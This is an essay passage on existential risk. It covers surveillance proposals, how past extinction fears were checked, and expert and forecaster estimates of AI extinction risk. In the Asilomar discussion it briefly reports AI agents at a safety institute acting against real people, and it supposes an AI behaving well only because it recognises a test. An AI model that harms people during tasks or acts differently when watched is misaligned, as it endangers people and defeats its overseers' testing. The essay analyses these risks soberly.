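The economist Robin Hanson doubts that small groups can yet do more damage than they used to. In his 2018 post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he wrote that he had never seen data showing such a trend, whether with guns, germs, computers or anything else. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that one person acting alone could kill no more people than 2,000 years earlier. Anders Sandberg, who studies existential risk, also found no strong trend. He estimates that nuclear weapons are no more lethal per dollar than assault rifles, and they need large support teams.

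A single pilot killed 149 other people by deliberately crashing a Germanwings airliner in 2015, but an arsonist could have killed as many in a crowded wooden theatre centuries ago, so the crash doesn't show much of a trend in how many people one person can kill. Cost per death is a less convincing measure, because a thief who stole a bomb would not have to pay to build it.

Hanson's objection is a good reason to doubt that individuals have been growing steadily more destructive. It is weaker against Bostrom's argument, because a black ball could appear without any earlier trend. Murder rates up to 1933 could not have shown whether a nuclear bomb could be made from glass and a battery. Nielsen suggests asking how vulnerable the world is instead of whether it is vulnerable. In his view, no country could have threatened humanity's survival in 1900, but by 1960 the great powers plausibly could,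 at enormous expense. He thinks bioengineering now plausibly puts world-changing destruction within reach of smaller groups.

### Watching everyone

If a black ball gave individuals the power to destroy cities, Bostrom thinks the police would have to prevent every attempt. He describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a neck tag fitted with cameras and microphones. AI analyses the recordings and alerts an officer to anything suspicious. He calculates that this would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1% of the world's output.

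Bostrom says the risk of a black ball is one reason for more surveillance and stronger global government, but he leaves others to weigh it against the drawbacks and doesn't recommend building a surveillance system now. He admits that surveillance could protect dictators and make people afraid to hold unusual opinions, and that a world government in the wrong hands might stay there for good. He also warns against waiting, though, because a surveillance system would take years to build and a recipe for mass destruction could spread online within hours.

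The system would also have to be extremely accurate. Suppose it watches 8.2 billion people, 8,200 of whom are planning an attack. If it catches 99% of the plotters and wrongly accuses one innocent person in 1,000, it will make about 8.2 million false accusations, or roughly 1,000 for every real plotter. Bostrom thinks that after the loss of a few great cities, the public might accept locking up 100 innocent people for each plotter, but this system would accuse ten times as many. It would also miss 82 plotters. That might be tolerable if each could destroy one city, but the system would be useless if one person could release a germ that kills billions. Human officers could clear many of the innocent people, although they would probably let some plotters go too.

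Surveillance of citizens does little to stop governments from causing a disaster, so Bostrom pairs it with global government. Tabarrok considers that combination itself a catastrophic risk. States have committed many of the worst mass killings in history against people inside their own borders, and nobody could flee a world state. *Democratising Risk*, a critique of research on existential risk, uses the term "response risk" for the danger that a proposed remedy does more harm than good.

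Ćirković adds that oppression could create more people who want to destroy everything. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites an alien invasion after Red Guards kill her father. A novel is weak evidence, and by Bostrom's reasoning, doubling the number of such people would raise the risk only modestly. But if surveillance missed some plotters and created new ones, it would do little to justify the loss of privacy.

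More limited kinds of monitoring avoid some of these problems. Nielsen notes that nearly every successful safety system, from smoke detectors to nuclear inspections, involves some monitoring, and he wants designs that don't depend on trusting whoever runs them. Encryption can let a company check a DNA order against a list of dangerous sequences without reading the rest of the order. Physicists are working on ways for an inspector to confirm that a warhead is real without learning how it works. These methods are useful only where there is something specific to check, so they would not have helped in Bostrom's imaginary world, where the ingredients were in every kitchen.

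## How earlier fears of extinction were checked

Scientists have worried before that their own work might cause a worldwide disaster. They feared that a nuclear bomb would set fire to the air, that a particle collider would destroy the Earth, that gene splicing would create new plagues, and that tiny self-copying machines would consume all living things. None of this has happened, but the evidence against some of these fears was much stronger than the evidence against others.

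### Igniting the atmosphere

Air is mostly nitrogen, and nitrogen nuclei release energy if they collide hard enough to fuse. During the Second World War, the physicist Edward Teller worried that an atomic explosion might start a runaway reaction in the air. According to Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, he took the problem to other physicists, including Hans Bethe, head of the theoretical division of the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb.

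A fire spreads only if the burning part heats the part next to it enough to light it. In 1946 Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller applied this test to air in a report written at the project's Los Alamos laboratory. They compared the energy that fusion would add to very hot air with the energy the air would lose as radiation, most of which would escape because air is transparent to it. If the loss exceeds the gain at every temperature, the reaction dies out.

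Nobody had measured how often colliding nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists deliberately overestimated the danger by assuming that every direct hit would cause fusion. Even then, the heated air would lose energy faster than fusion released it. The margin shrank as the air got hotter, but the losses were still about 1.6 times the gains at around 116 billion degrees, thousands of times hotter than the centre of the Sun. To keep a reaction going, a bomb would have to heat a ball of air at least 57 metres in radius. Heating just the nuclei in that ball to 116 billion degrees would take more than 20,000 megatons, while the largest bomb ever tested released 50.

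Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, considers the report a fairly definitive refutation. He notes that it left open a remote possibility of some more complicated kind of burning, and that it called for further work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. The report came a year after the first bomb test, although physicists had done similar calculations earlier. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, found that neither the air nor the sea could sustain such a reaction. The oceans would need 20 times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and even then it would take a bomb of 20 million megatons to ignite them.

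The claim sometimes made that the physicists accepted a three-in-a-million chance of destroying the world comes from a 1959 interview with Arthur Compton, a leader of the project. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes him as preferring "the slavery of the Nazis" to that risk. He reportedly said he would have stopped the test if the chance had been above three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. The report compared energies and contained no odds, and Kent can't see how any calculation could have produced such a number. When Kent asked Bethe about it in 2000, Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up and said it was far too large.

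### Castle Bravo

Eight years later, physicists at the same laboratory seriously underestimated the power of a hydrogen bomb. The bomb, Castle Bravo, released 15 megatons instead of the expected 6 when the United States tested it at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific on 1 March 1954. Fallout sickened people on nearby islands, and the authorities evacuated 236 Marshall Islanders, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014). The fallout also contaminated the 23 crew members of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died that September.

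The usual explanation, which Bostrom and Brookings' *Castle Bravo* both give, is that the designers thought lithium-7, one form of lithium in the fuel, would do almost nothing, but fast neutrons can turn it into more fuel. This is plausible because physicists did underestimate that reaction at the time. Their estimate of how readily it happens rose more than sixfold between March and July 1954.

But two Los Alamos physicists, Bates and Chadwick, say the explanation is wrong in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project* (2024). In their modern simulations of the bomb, lithium-7 adds little to the explosion, and a colleague at Livermore got similar results with different software. Bates and Chadwick suspect that the designers misjudged something else, perhaps how the bomb's materials behave under extreme pressure, but say we may never know the real reason.

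The Bravo prediction was too low by a factor of 2.5, which is larger than the smallest safety margin in the ignition report. This is less alarming than it sounds because Bravo's designers were trying to predict the explosion accurately, whereas the ignition report used assumptions chosen to exaggerate the danger. A worst-case calculation can still lead to the right conclusion despite errors that would make a best guess badly wrong. Still, experts were badly wrong about a device they had built themselves, and many of them then believed the wrong explanation for 70 years.

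### When the safety argument may be wrong

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is the chance only if the report's argument is sound. The theory behind it could be false, the model could leave out something important, or someone could have made a slip in the arithmetic. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound, the full probability is:

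P(*X*) = P(*X*|*A*) P(*A*) + P(*X*|not *A*) P(not *A*)

Here P(*X*|*A*) is the chance of catastrophe if the argument is sound, which is the number in the report. Say there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. Then:

P(*X*) = (0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001

The risk is now about one in a million, a thousand times higher than in the report. Almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. With the same two guesses, the correction makes no real difference to a large risk and completely outweighs a tiny one:

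| Risk calculated in the report | Risk after allowing for a flawed argument |
| --- | --- |
| 1 in 10 | about 1 in 10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in a million | about 1 in 500,000 |
| 1 in a billion | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in 10⁴⁰ | about 1 in a million |

The last row is a real example. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, said the chance of its collider causing a black-hole disaster was less than 1 in 10⁴⁰. No human argument is reliable enough to support a probability that small.

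Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the top ones, so one in 1,000 is not a pessimistic guess for how often arguments fail. Their paper also contains a mistake, since it uses the lithium story as its main example of a faulty model, but this hardly weakens its case.

The weak point is the other guess, the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea what it should be. Something can be safe even if the argument for its safety is flawed. If the chance of catastrophe after a failed argument were also one in a billion, the total risk would stay at about one in a billion. So the formula is a good reason to distrust very small numbers, but we can't use it to calculate the real one.

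It also suggests a remedy, which is to find several arguments that don't depend on each other. If two such arguments each have a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million.

### Particle colliders

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory, in New York State, was preparing to start a collider that would smash gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the physicist Frank Wilczek called one of the disasters that people had suggested the collider could cause "not plausible" in print, and the media then raised more questions about safety. Brookhaven asked Wilczek and three other physicists to review the danger.

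Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, considered three ways the collider might cause a disaster. It might make a black hole that swallowed the Earth. It might make a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter that would turn ordinary matter into more of itself. Or it might shift empty space into a more stable state, a change that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

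Nature has already done similar experiments. Cosmic rays are fast particles from space, and they have been hitting each other, the Moon and the stars for billions of years. Jaffe and colleagues cite an estimate that 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions have happened in the part of the universe that could have affected us. They expected 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in the collider's lifetime, which limits the chance that it would destroy empty space to about:

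2 × 10¹¹ ÷ 10⁴⁷ = 2 × 10⁻³⁶

CERN made the same kind of argument for its Large Hadron Collider (LHC). In the *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008), about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ cosmic rays with at least the LHC's energy hit each square centimetre of the Earth per second. The Earth's surface is 5.1 × 10¹⁸ square centimetres and its age is about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ seconds, so the total is:

5 × 10⁻¹⁴ × 5.1 × 10¹⁸ × 1.4 × 10¹⁷ ≈ 3.6 × 10²²

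That equals about 100,000 complete LHC programmes on Earth alone.

However, the products of cosmic-ray and collider collisions can move at different speeds. A cosmic ray hits a particle that is nearly at rest, so whatever the collision produces keeps moving very fast and might fly straight through the Earth. In a collider, two beams meet head-on, and some of the products could be slow enough to stay on Earth.

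Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, tested the fear of tiny black holes by assuming, one after another, that their reasons for reassurance were wrong. Tiny black holes should evaporate almost at once. If they don't, they should have an electric charge, and charged black holes made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth or the Sun long ago, yet both survive. If the black holes somehow lose their charge, what happens depends on the distance below which gravity behaves unusually. If that distance is less than about 20 nanometres, a black hole would grow too slowly to matter before the Sun dies. If it is more than about 1.5 nanometres, black holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed very dense stars that astronomers can still see. These ranges overlap, so together they cover every case.

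This is a much stronger argument than a count of cosmic rays, because several separate pieces of physics would have to be wrong at once. The evidence about strangelets has more gaps. The Moon has survived some 10²⁸ collisions between iron nuclei, but perhaps only gold nuclei make strangelets. Other physicists argued from the survival of stars, but a strangelet might decay before it reached one. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, found more such gaps but agreed that none affected the theoretical reasons for thinking that dangerous strangelets don't exist. Jaffe and colleagues relied mainly on those reasons.

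Kent's larger complaint was about how much risk the physicists had called safe. One team calculated that the chance of disaster was at most 2 in 100 million over ten years and called that a stringent bound. For 6 billion people, a chance that high would mean an average of 120 deaths. In their first version, Jaffe and colleagues wrote of "a comfortable margin of error" for limits as weak as about one in 10,000. They removed the phrase after Kent objected, but by then, as Kent understood it, the US government had approved the experiments partly on the basis of the original. These numbers are upper limits, and the actual risk could be zero. But Kent is right that physicists shouldn't decide alone, after building the machine, how much risk to everyone is acceptable.

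Both colliders have since run for years. A more powerful machine would need a new check. *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production* (Sokolov and Pshirkov, 2016) begins one for a proposed collider with about seven times the LHC's design energy.

### Gene splicing

Recombinant DNA combines genes from different sources. In the early 1970s the biochemist Paul Berg was joining other genes to the DNA of a monkey virus that carries tumour genes. Another scientist, Robert Pollack, warned that the tumour genes might end up in *E. coli*, a common laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Berg couldn't be certain that his staff were safe, so he held off. In July 1974 he and other researchers published a letter asking everyone to pause such work until a conference had assessed the dangers. Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's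 *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, all of them observed the pause.

About 150 scientists met at Asilomar in February 1975, along with lawyers and 16 journalists, to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) gave the scientists' lack of data as the reason for caution. Under the statement, most experiments could go ahead with precautions that matched their estimated risk. Scientists would start with strict precautions and adjust them as they learned more. A few experiments would have to wait, including any that copied DNA from highly dangerous germs.

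In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued rules for experiments that splice DNA from one organism into another. Laboratories had to meet one of four levels of physical protection, from ordinary good practice up to airlocks and showers. Some work also required weakened bacteria, of which only one in 100 million would be likely to survive outside. A litre of dense culture contains roughly a trillion bacteria, so about 10,000 could still survive, and neither kind of protection was enough alone. The rules allowed for changes as experience grew, and within a few years researchers had found that the dangers were minimal.

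Berg wrote in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* (2004) that scientists had by then done hundreds of millions of experiments without any documented harm to public health. If they had done 300 million, the rule of thumb for harms that never appear in a trial would put the average risk below about one in 100 million per experiment. But that average covers ordinary research, so it is very weak evidence about the risk from someone trying to make a dangerous germ. The Asilomar conference also left biological weapons out of its discussions.

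Few people in the Asilomar debate predicted extinction, so it is also a poor example of a false prediction of extinction. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) describes how scientists mostly worried that genes for cancer or drug resistance would escape from the laboratory. Experiments could settle that worry because a small accident would probably have made only a few people ill, and others could have learned from it. By contrast, the first escape of mirror life might be impossible to reverse.

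### Grey goo

In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the engineer Eric Drexler imagined molecule-sized machines that could build almost anything, including copies of themselves. If each machine made a copy every 1,000 seconds, one would become about 69 billion in ten hours. In less than two days they would outweigh the Earth, if they didn't run out of raw materials. Drexler warned that tough versions of these machines could spread like pollen and destroy all life within days, a scenario people called "grey goo".

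Nobody could test this, because nobody knew how to build the machines. Robert Freitas published the first quantitative study, *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*, in 2000, but the main change came from Drexler. In 2004 he and Chris Phoenix argued that small factories could make the same products more simply and efficiently with machines that don't copy themselves. *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004) reports that they still considered runaway copying possible under the laws of physics, but thought it would be difficult and would have to be designed deliberately. In Times Higher Education's *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler called the scenario "an obsolete distraction" from more serious concerns about nanotechnology.

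Drexler's revision removed the main reason to expect grey goo, the belief that useful nanotechnology would need self-copying machines. Grey goo may still be possible, and someone could still try to make it deliberately.

### Were past panics always wrong?

People often argue that the fear of AI is probably baseless because earlier generations panicked about new technology for no reason. This argument has some merit, since unfamiliar things frighten people and frightening stories sell newspapers.

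Most of the famous panics had nothing to do with extinction. In 1954 a US Senate subcommittee held hearings on whether comic books turned children into criminals. Nobody thought comics would cause extinction, so the fact that they were fairly harmless is no evidence about engineered pathogens or AI. Some warnings about health, such as those about asbestos and leaded petrol, were right. A list of panics also leaves out dangers that nobody panicked about, such as CFCs before 1974.

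Only a handful of past claims concerned human extinction. Physicists used facts about nitrogen and radiation to answer the claim that a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere, but those facts don't apply to other technologies. Dismissing a new claim requires equivalent facts about the new technology.

Counting false alarms about extinction can also mislead, because nobody would be left to record a true one. Suppose there are two groups of a million planets each, and people on every planet invent ten risky technologies. Each invention has a 1% chance of killing everyone on the safer planets and a 50% chance on the riskier ones. People would survive on about 904,000 of the safer planets and about 980 of the riskier ones. Historians on all the surviving planets would have the same record of ten warnings and no extinctions.

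Survival is still some evidence of safety. Historians remain on more than 900 times as many safer planets as riskier ones, so a historian who knew nothing else might reasonably bet on living on a safer one. Philosophers disagree about whether that reasoning works. Either way, a clean record is much weaker evidence about extinction than about plane crashes, because a plane crash leaves plenty of people alive to record it.

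*How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) points out that the 10⁴⁷ cosmic-ray collisions are weaker evidence that colliders are safe than they seem, since we would not be here to count them if one had destroyed our part of the universe. The argument from dense stars mostly avoids this problem, because a black hole could destroy a distant star without harming us. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) describes a similar distortion in the Earth's record of natural disasters.

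Tegmark and Bostrom tried to get around the bias by using the Earth's age. They reasoned that if something often destroyed planets, most observers would live on planets that formed early. Since the Earth formed fairly late, they concluded that such natural disasters happen at most once in a billion years. *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* objects that if disasters strike at a constant rate, a planet's chance of lasting a given time doesn't depend on when it formed. It adds that the argument would work only for disasters that also stop new planets from forming, which most of the proposed ones would not.

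### Which of these tests work for AI?

Physicists could check whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere because they had equations for how nitrogen gains and loses energy, and they could assume the worst value for every unknown. Nobody can check advanced AI this way, because there are no such equations for what a very capable system would try to do or how well it could persuade people. Physics does limit what the system could do with a known weapon, and RAND's researchers used such limits to rule out extinction by nuclear war.

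No natural event has tested whether AI could cause human extinction. The closest is the evolution of humans, who have wiped out many other species, mostly without meaning to. But humans evolved to survive and compete, and companies train AI in a very different way, so we can't learn much from the comparison.

Drexler asked whether anyone needs to build the dangerous version of a technology. There was no demand for grey goo, whereas customers want AI agents that can work for weeks on their own. Narrow AI tools could provide many of the benefits of AI, but not all of them.

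The formula of Ord and colleagues matters less for AI than for colliders, because it mainly corrects tiny numbers. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. They also come from expert judgement and not from a calculation. The formula applies to alarming arguments too, and for those it usually lowers the estimate. Suppose an argument gives a 90% chance of catastrophe, but there is only a 50% chance that it is sound, and the risk would otherwise be 2%. The total is then:

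(0.9 × 0.5) + (0.02 × 0.5) = 46%

That is about half the original estimate, but still an enormous risk.

The approach from Asilomar fits AI best. Developers can test weaker systems first, keep them isolated, and relax the rules only as evidence builds up. The UK's AI Security Institute did something like this in 2026, when it paused its riskiest tests after its agents acted against real people. But the method assumes that a good result in the laboratory predicts what happens outside. That may not hold for an AI, which, unlike a weakened bacterium, might behave well because it recognises that it is being tested.

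A pause would also be harder to arrange now. In 1974 the people who asked for one were doing the research themselves, and everyone complied. In 2004 Berg doubted that another Asilomar conference would work for the scientific disputes of that time, partly because so many people had money at stake.

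## Who says a technology could end humanity, and why

Money can lead people to understate or exaggerate a danger. A company may play down the harm its product could do, and critics suspect AI companies of playing it up. This section therefore begins with people who estimated several dangers at once, most of whom had nothing to sell.

### Forecasters and experts

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear, biological and other risks. They first made forecasts alone, then discussed them within their own group, then joined mixed teams, and finally reviewed another team's reasoning. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts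 more accurate.

The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. They counted a world population below 5,000 as extinction, although a few thousand survivors might recover. The table gives the median forecasts for the period up to 2100.

| Cause | Superforecasters, catastrophe | Superforecasters, extinction | Experts, catastrophe | Experts, extinction |
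| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI | 2.1% | 0.38% | 12% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% | 8% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 3% | 1% |
| All causes | 9% | 1% | 20% | 6% |

The experts thought extinction from AI was about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. Both groups thought it roughly five times as likely as extinction from nuclear weapons, even though the superforecasters considered a nuclear catastrophe more likely than an AI catastrophe. The superforecasters evidently thought an AI catastrophe would be harder to survive. Dividing their extinction estimates by their catastrophe estimates suggests they expected about one in six AI catastrophes to end in extinction, compared with one in 54 nuclear catastrophes. That would make sense if they thought an AI might go on to look for survivors.

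The organisers hoped that discussion would bring the experts and superforecasters closer to agreement. Karger (2023), in *Forecasting Existential Risks*, reports that it hardly did, and that they disagreed most about AI. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* also reports that the groups failed to converge. The experts had months and a financial incentive to persuade the superforecasters, but the superforecasters did not change their views. Karger calls the reason for this the most pressing question for later research.

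The Institute could check some of the shorter-range forecasts in 2025. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%, that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. This is a good reason to trust the superforecasters less on how fast AI will improve, but a weaker reason to raise their extinction figure, because the Institute found no clear link between how well people had predicted the near future and how much they worried about extinction.

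### What AI researchers think

The largest survey of AI researchers found a similar range of opinion. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. It randomly assigned respondents different versions of the question about extinction.

| What the researchers had to estimate | Median | Mean |
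| --- | --- | --- |
| AI causes extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, because people can't control the AI | 10% | 19.4% |
| The same as the first, within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high answers. About 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of those optimists gave extremely bad outcomes, such as extinction, at least a 5% chance.

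Losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so the second outcome in the table can't be more likely than the first, yet its median is twice as high. The people who answered the two versions may have differed by chance, and many people give round numbers like 5% and 10%. But the wording also mattered elsewhere in the survey. When asked about two nearly identical events, the researchers gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but that machines could fully take over every occupation only by 2116.

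Only about 15% of the researchers Grace and colleagues contacted replied, and those who worry about AI may have been more willing to answer. AI researchers also aren't necessarily experts on whether an island population would survive a hostile AI.

### What the numbers can't tell us

Insurers can estimate the chance of a house fire because they have records of millions of houses. There are no records of technology causing human extinction, so these percentages only show how likely people think it is. Even if the median answer is 5%, the true risk could be close to zero or above 50%.

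Time won't do much to settle who was right either. If people are still here in 2100, that will favour the superforecasters' 1% for all causes over the experts' 6%, but only by a factor of:

0.99 ÷ 0.94 ≈ 1.05

That is almost no evidence. The Institute couldn't wait until 2100 to pay the winners, so it rewarded forecasters on the long-range questions partly for predicting what other participants would say. This method encourages forecasters to consider other views, but it can't reward them for being right about extinction.

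The estimates show that worry about AI is common among people who study it and isn't limited to a few company heads. But almost nobody surveyed was certain of disaster. Comparisons within one person's answers are probably more reliable than the answers themselves. Someone who is too gloomy about everything will give inflated figures for both AI and nuclear war, but the ratio between them may still be accurate.

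### September 2026

On 9 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He accused both companies of racing to build self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives" (quoted in Tom's Hardware, *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*).

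Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly agreed with much of this while staying in his job. He wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance of that happening within ten years above 10%. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, he added that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that he considered the risk from current models low. He feared later systems that come from AI improving AI.

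Coxon's post had more than 110 million views within days. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* noted that the singer Sheryl Crow had joined in. Some people thought Hubinger's post was a terrible public-relations mistake. Others called it deliberate fear marketing, since Anthropic was about to go public in an offering that could value it at $2 trillion. Senator Bernie Sanders, who had proposed a ban on superintelligence, invited other senators to a briefing on AI's dangers.

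Hubinger's 10% chance over ten years is about 1% a year, roughly the yearly risk of death for an American in their early sixties. The superforecasters' 0.38%, spread evenly over the years from 2022 to 2100, is 0.005% a year, about 200 times lower. Four years of rapid progress between the two estimates could explain some of that gap, but most of it must be disagreement, because Hubinger's figure is also far above the experts' 3%.

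Reporters tend to group such estimates under the name "p(doom)", even though people mean different things by it. Axios lists Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of 10% to 20% and Elon Musk's of up to 20%. It also quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as giving a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) describes Amodei's figure as the chance that AI destroys humanity, which is more specific than what he told Axios. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI and later joined its board, expected that superintelligence without better alignment would permanently escape our control, in which case "most people could die". That would be an existential catastrophe, but not necessarily human extinction.

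Axios also points out that people inside an AI company can use 10% as shorthand for having very little idea what will happen. People outside hear it as they would hear Boeing's head of safety say, just before takeoff, that the next generation of aircraft has a one in ten chance of ending in catastrophe. That reading seems only partly fair, because Boeing's figure would rest on long experience with earlier aircraft, while Hubinger's is a judgement about systems unlike any that exist yet. But it is hardly reassuring if someone has very little idea whether a product will kill everyone.

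### Builders who warned before

Scientists who worked on nuclear weapons were among the first to warn about them. In 1949 a committee of government advisers under Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory, opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Most of its members warned that the bomb could become a weapon of genocide. President Truman went ahead anyway. In 1954 the government revoked Oppenheimer's security clearance, and his opposition to the bomb was among the charges against him.

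The best-known warning came the next year, after fallout from the Castle Bravo test had sickened islanders and fishermen. On 9 July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell presented the Russell–Einstein Manifesto in London. Albert Einstein had signed it shortly before his death, and nearly all of its 11 signatories had won or would later win a Nobel Prize. They wrote that "the men who know most are the most gloomy" and that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race, mainly through radioactive dust.

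Most signatories of the Russell–Einstein Manifesto had not helped build the atomic bomb. Einstein had urged President Roosevelt in 1939 to pay attention to the possibility of such a weapon, but only the physicist Joseph Rotblat had worked at Los Alamos. None of them stood to profit from hydrogen bombs. They were probably wrong about extinction, at least with the weapons of their time, because the worldwide fallout would have been too thin to kill everyone. But they were right that a nuclear war would be an enormous disaster, and they could not have known about nuclear winter.

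Honest experts with nothing to gain can still overstate a danger. Hubinger, for example, could be completely sincere about the danger of AI and still be wrong by a factor of 200. People arguing about AI often overlook this and assume they must either believe the warnings or call the people who make them liars.

### The marketing charge

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, is one of the best-known critics of extinction talk. In *The AI Con* (2025), she and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that predictions of AI doom and promises of AI paradise are the same sales pitch, because both describe a text-predicting program as a nearly all-powerful mind. In their view, a company that warns of its product's terrible power is also advertising that power to customers and investors. They argue that lawmakers, meanwhile, think about imaginary machines and neglect the people whom AI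 harms now, such as workers under automated surveillance.

The historian Lee Vinsel coined the term "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that repeats a company's boasts but turns them into threats. In 2023, Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded Google's AI research team, accused some large companies of spreading fear of extinction because they wanted rules that would burden their competitors, especially those who give their models away.

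Bender and Hanna's accusation is about attracting customers, and Ng's is about keeping out rivals. A company could do both, but the two aims conflict somewhat, because an advertisement works best if people buy more of the product, while a campaign for regulation works only if politicians become frightened enough to restrict it.

The fear of AI is much older than the companies building it. Two early warnings came from men who had no AI product. Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, said in 1951 that we should expect machines to take control at some stage. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that an "ultraintelligent machine" would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to control it. Sam Altman said in February 2015 that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, months before he helped start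 OpenAI. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that he was working on AI's risks in 2016, five years before Anthropic existed.

AI companies did not invent the fear that AI could end humanity to sell chatbots, though they may now find it useful. Some founders started their companies because of that fear, which makes it hard to separate their beliefs from their business interests.

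People with little or no stake in the companies share the fear, though less strongly on average. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely, and Yoshua Bengio has spent his career mainly at a university. The superforecasters had no reason to promote AI and still ranked it above nuclear weapons as an extinction threat. But their estimate of the risk was much lower than the experts'. The gap could exist because working on AI makes people exaggerate its importance, or because it teaches them something about the risk.

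I suspect that sincere exaggeration of AI's power is a bigger problem than deliberate marketing. People who think AI will be extraordinarily powerful are more likely to take a job building it, and they then spend their days with others who think the same. It is also flattering to believe that your work will decide the fate of humanity.

Electric aircraft companies don't warn that their products could end the world because nobody would believe them. A believable warning, such as one about crashes, would lose sales, because danger makes an aircraft worse, just as a risk of fire makes a battery worse. But an AI that could outwit everyone would have to be very good at planning and persuasion, which customers want. So Bender and Hanna have a reasonable explanation for why warnings about a product's dangers might work as advertising only for AI. Arms manufacturers come closest, since they boast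 of destructive power, but they promise to direct it at the customer's enemies.

We can work out how much the charge would matter if it were true. Let *p* be the chance you would give to AI being an extinction threat before hearing from any company, and let *L* be how many times more likely companies are to warn if the threat is real than if it isn't. After hearing the warnings, the chance should be:

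*pL* ÷ (*pL* + 1 − *p*)

Suppose that, before any company warns of a danger, the chance that it is real is 5%. If companies are ten times as likely to warn about a real danger as about an imaginary one, their warnings raise that chance to about 34%. If they are equally likely to warn either way, it stays at 5%. It falls below 5% only if they are more likely to warn when the danger is imaginary, perhaps because a disappointing product needs more hype. So even a warning made purely for profit would usually leave the estimate unchanged, and we would still need to examine the technical arguments.

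### What companies tell investors

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, is partly a sales document and partly a legal precaution. A company that wants to sell shares to the American public has to publish a prospectus listing what could go wrong, and investors who lose money can sue if it leaves out something serious.

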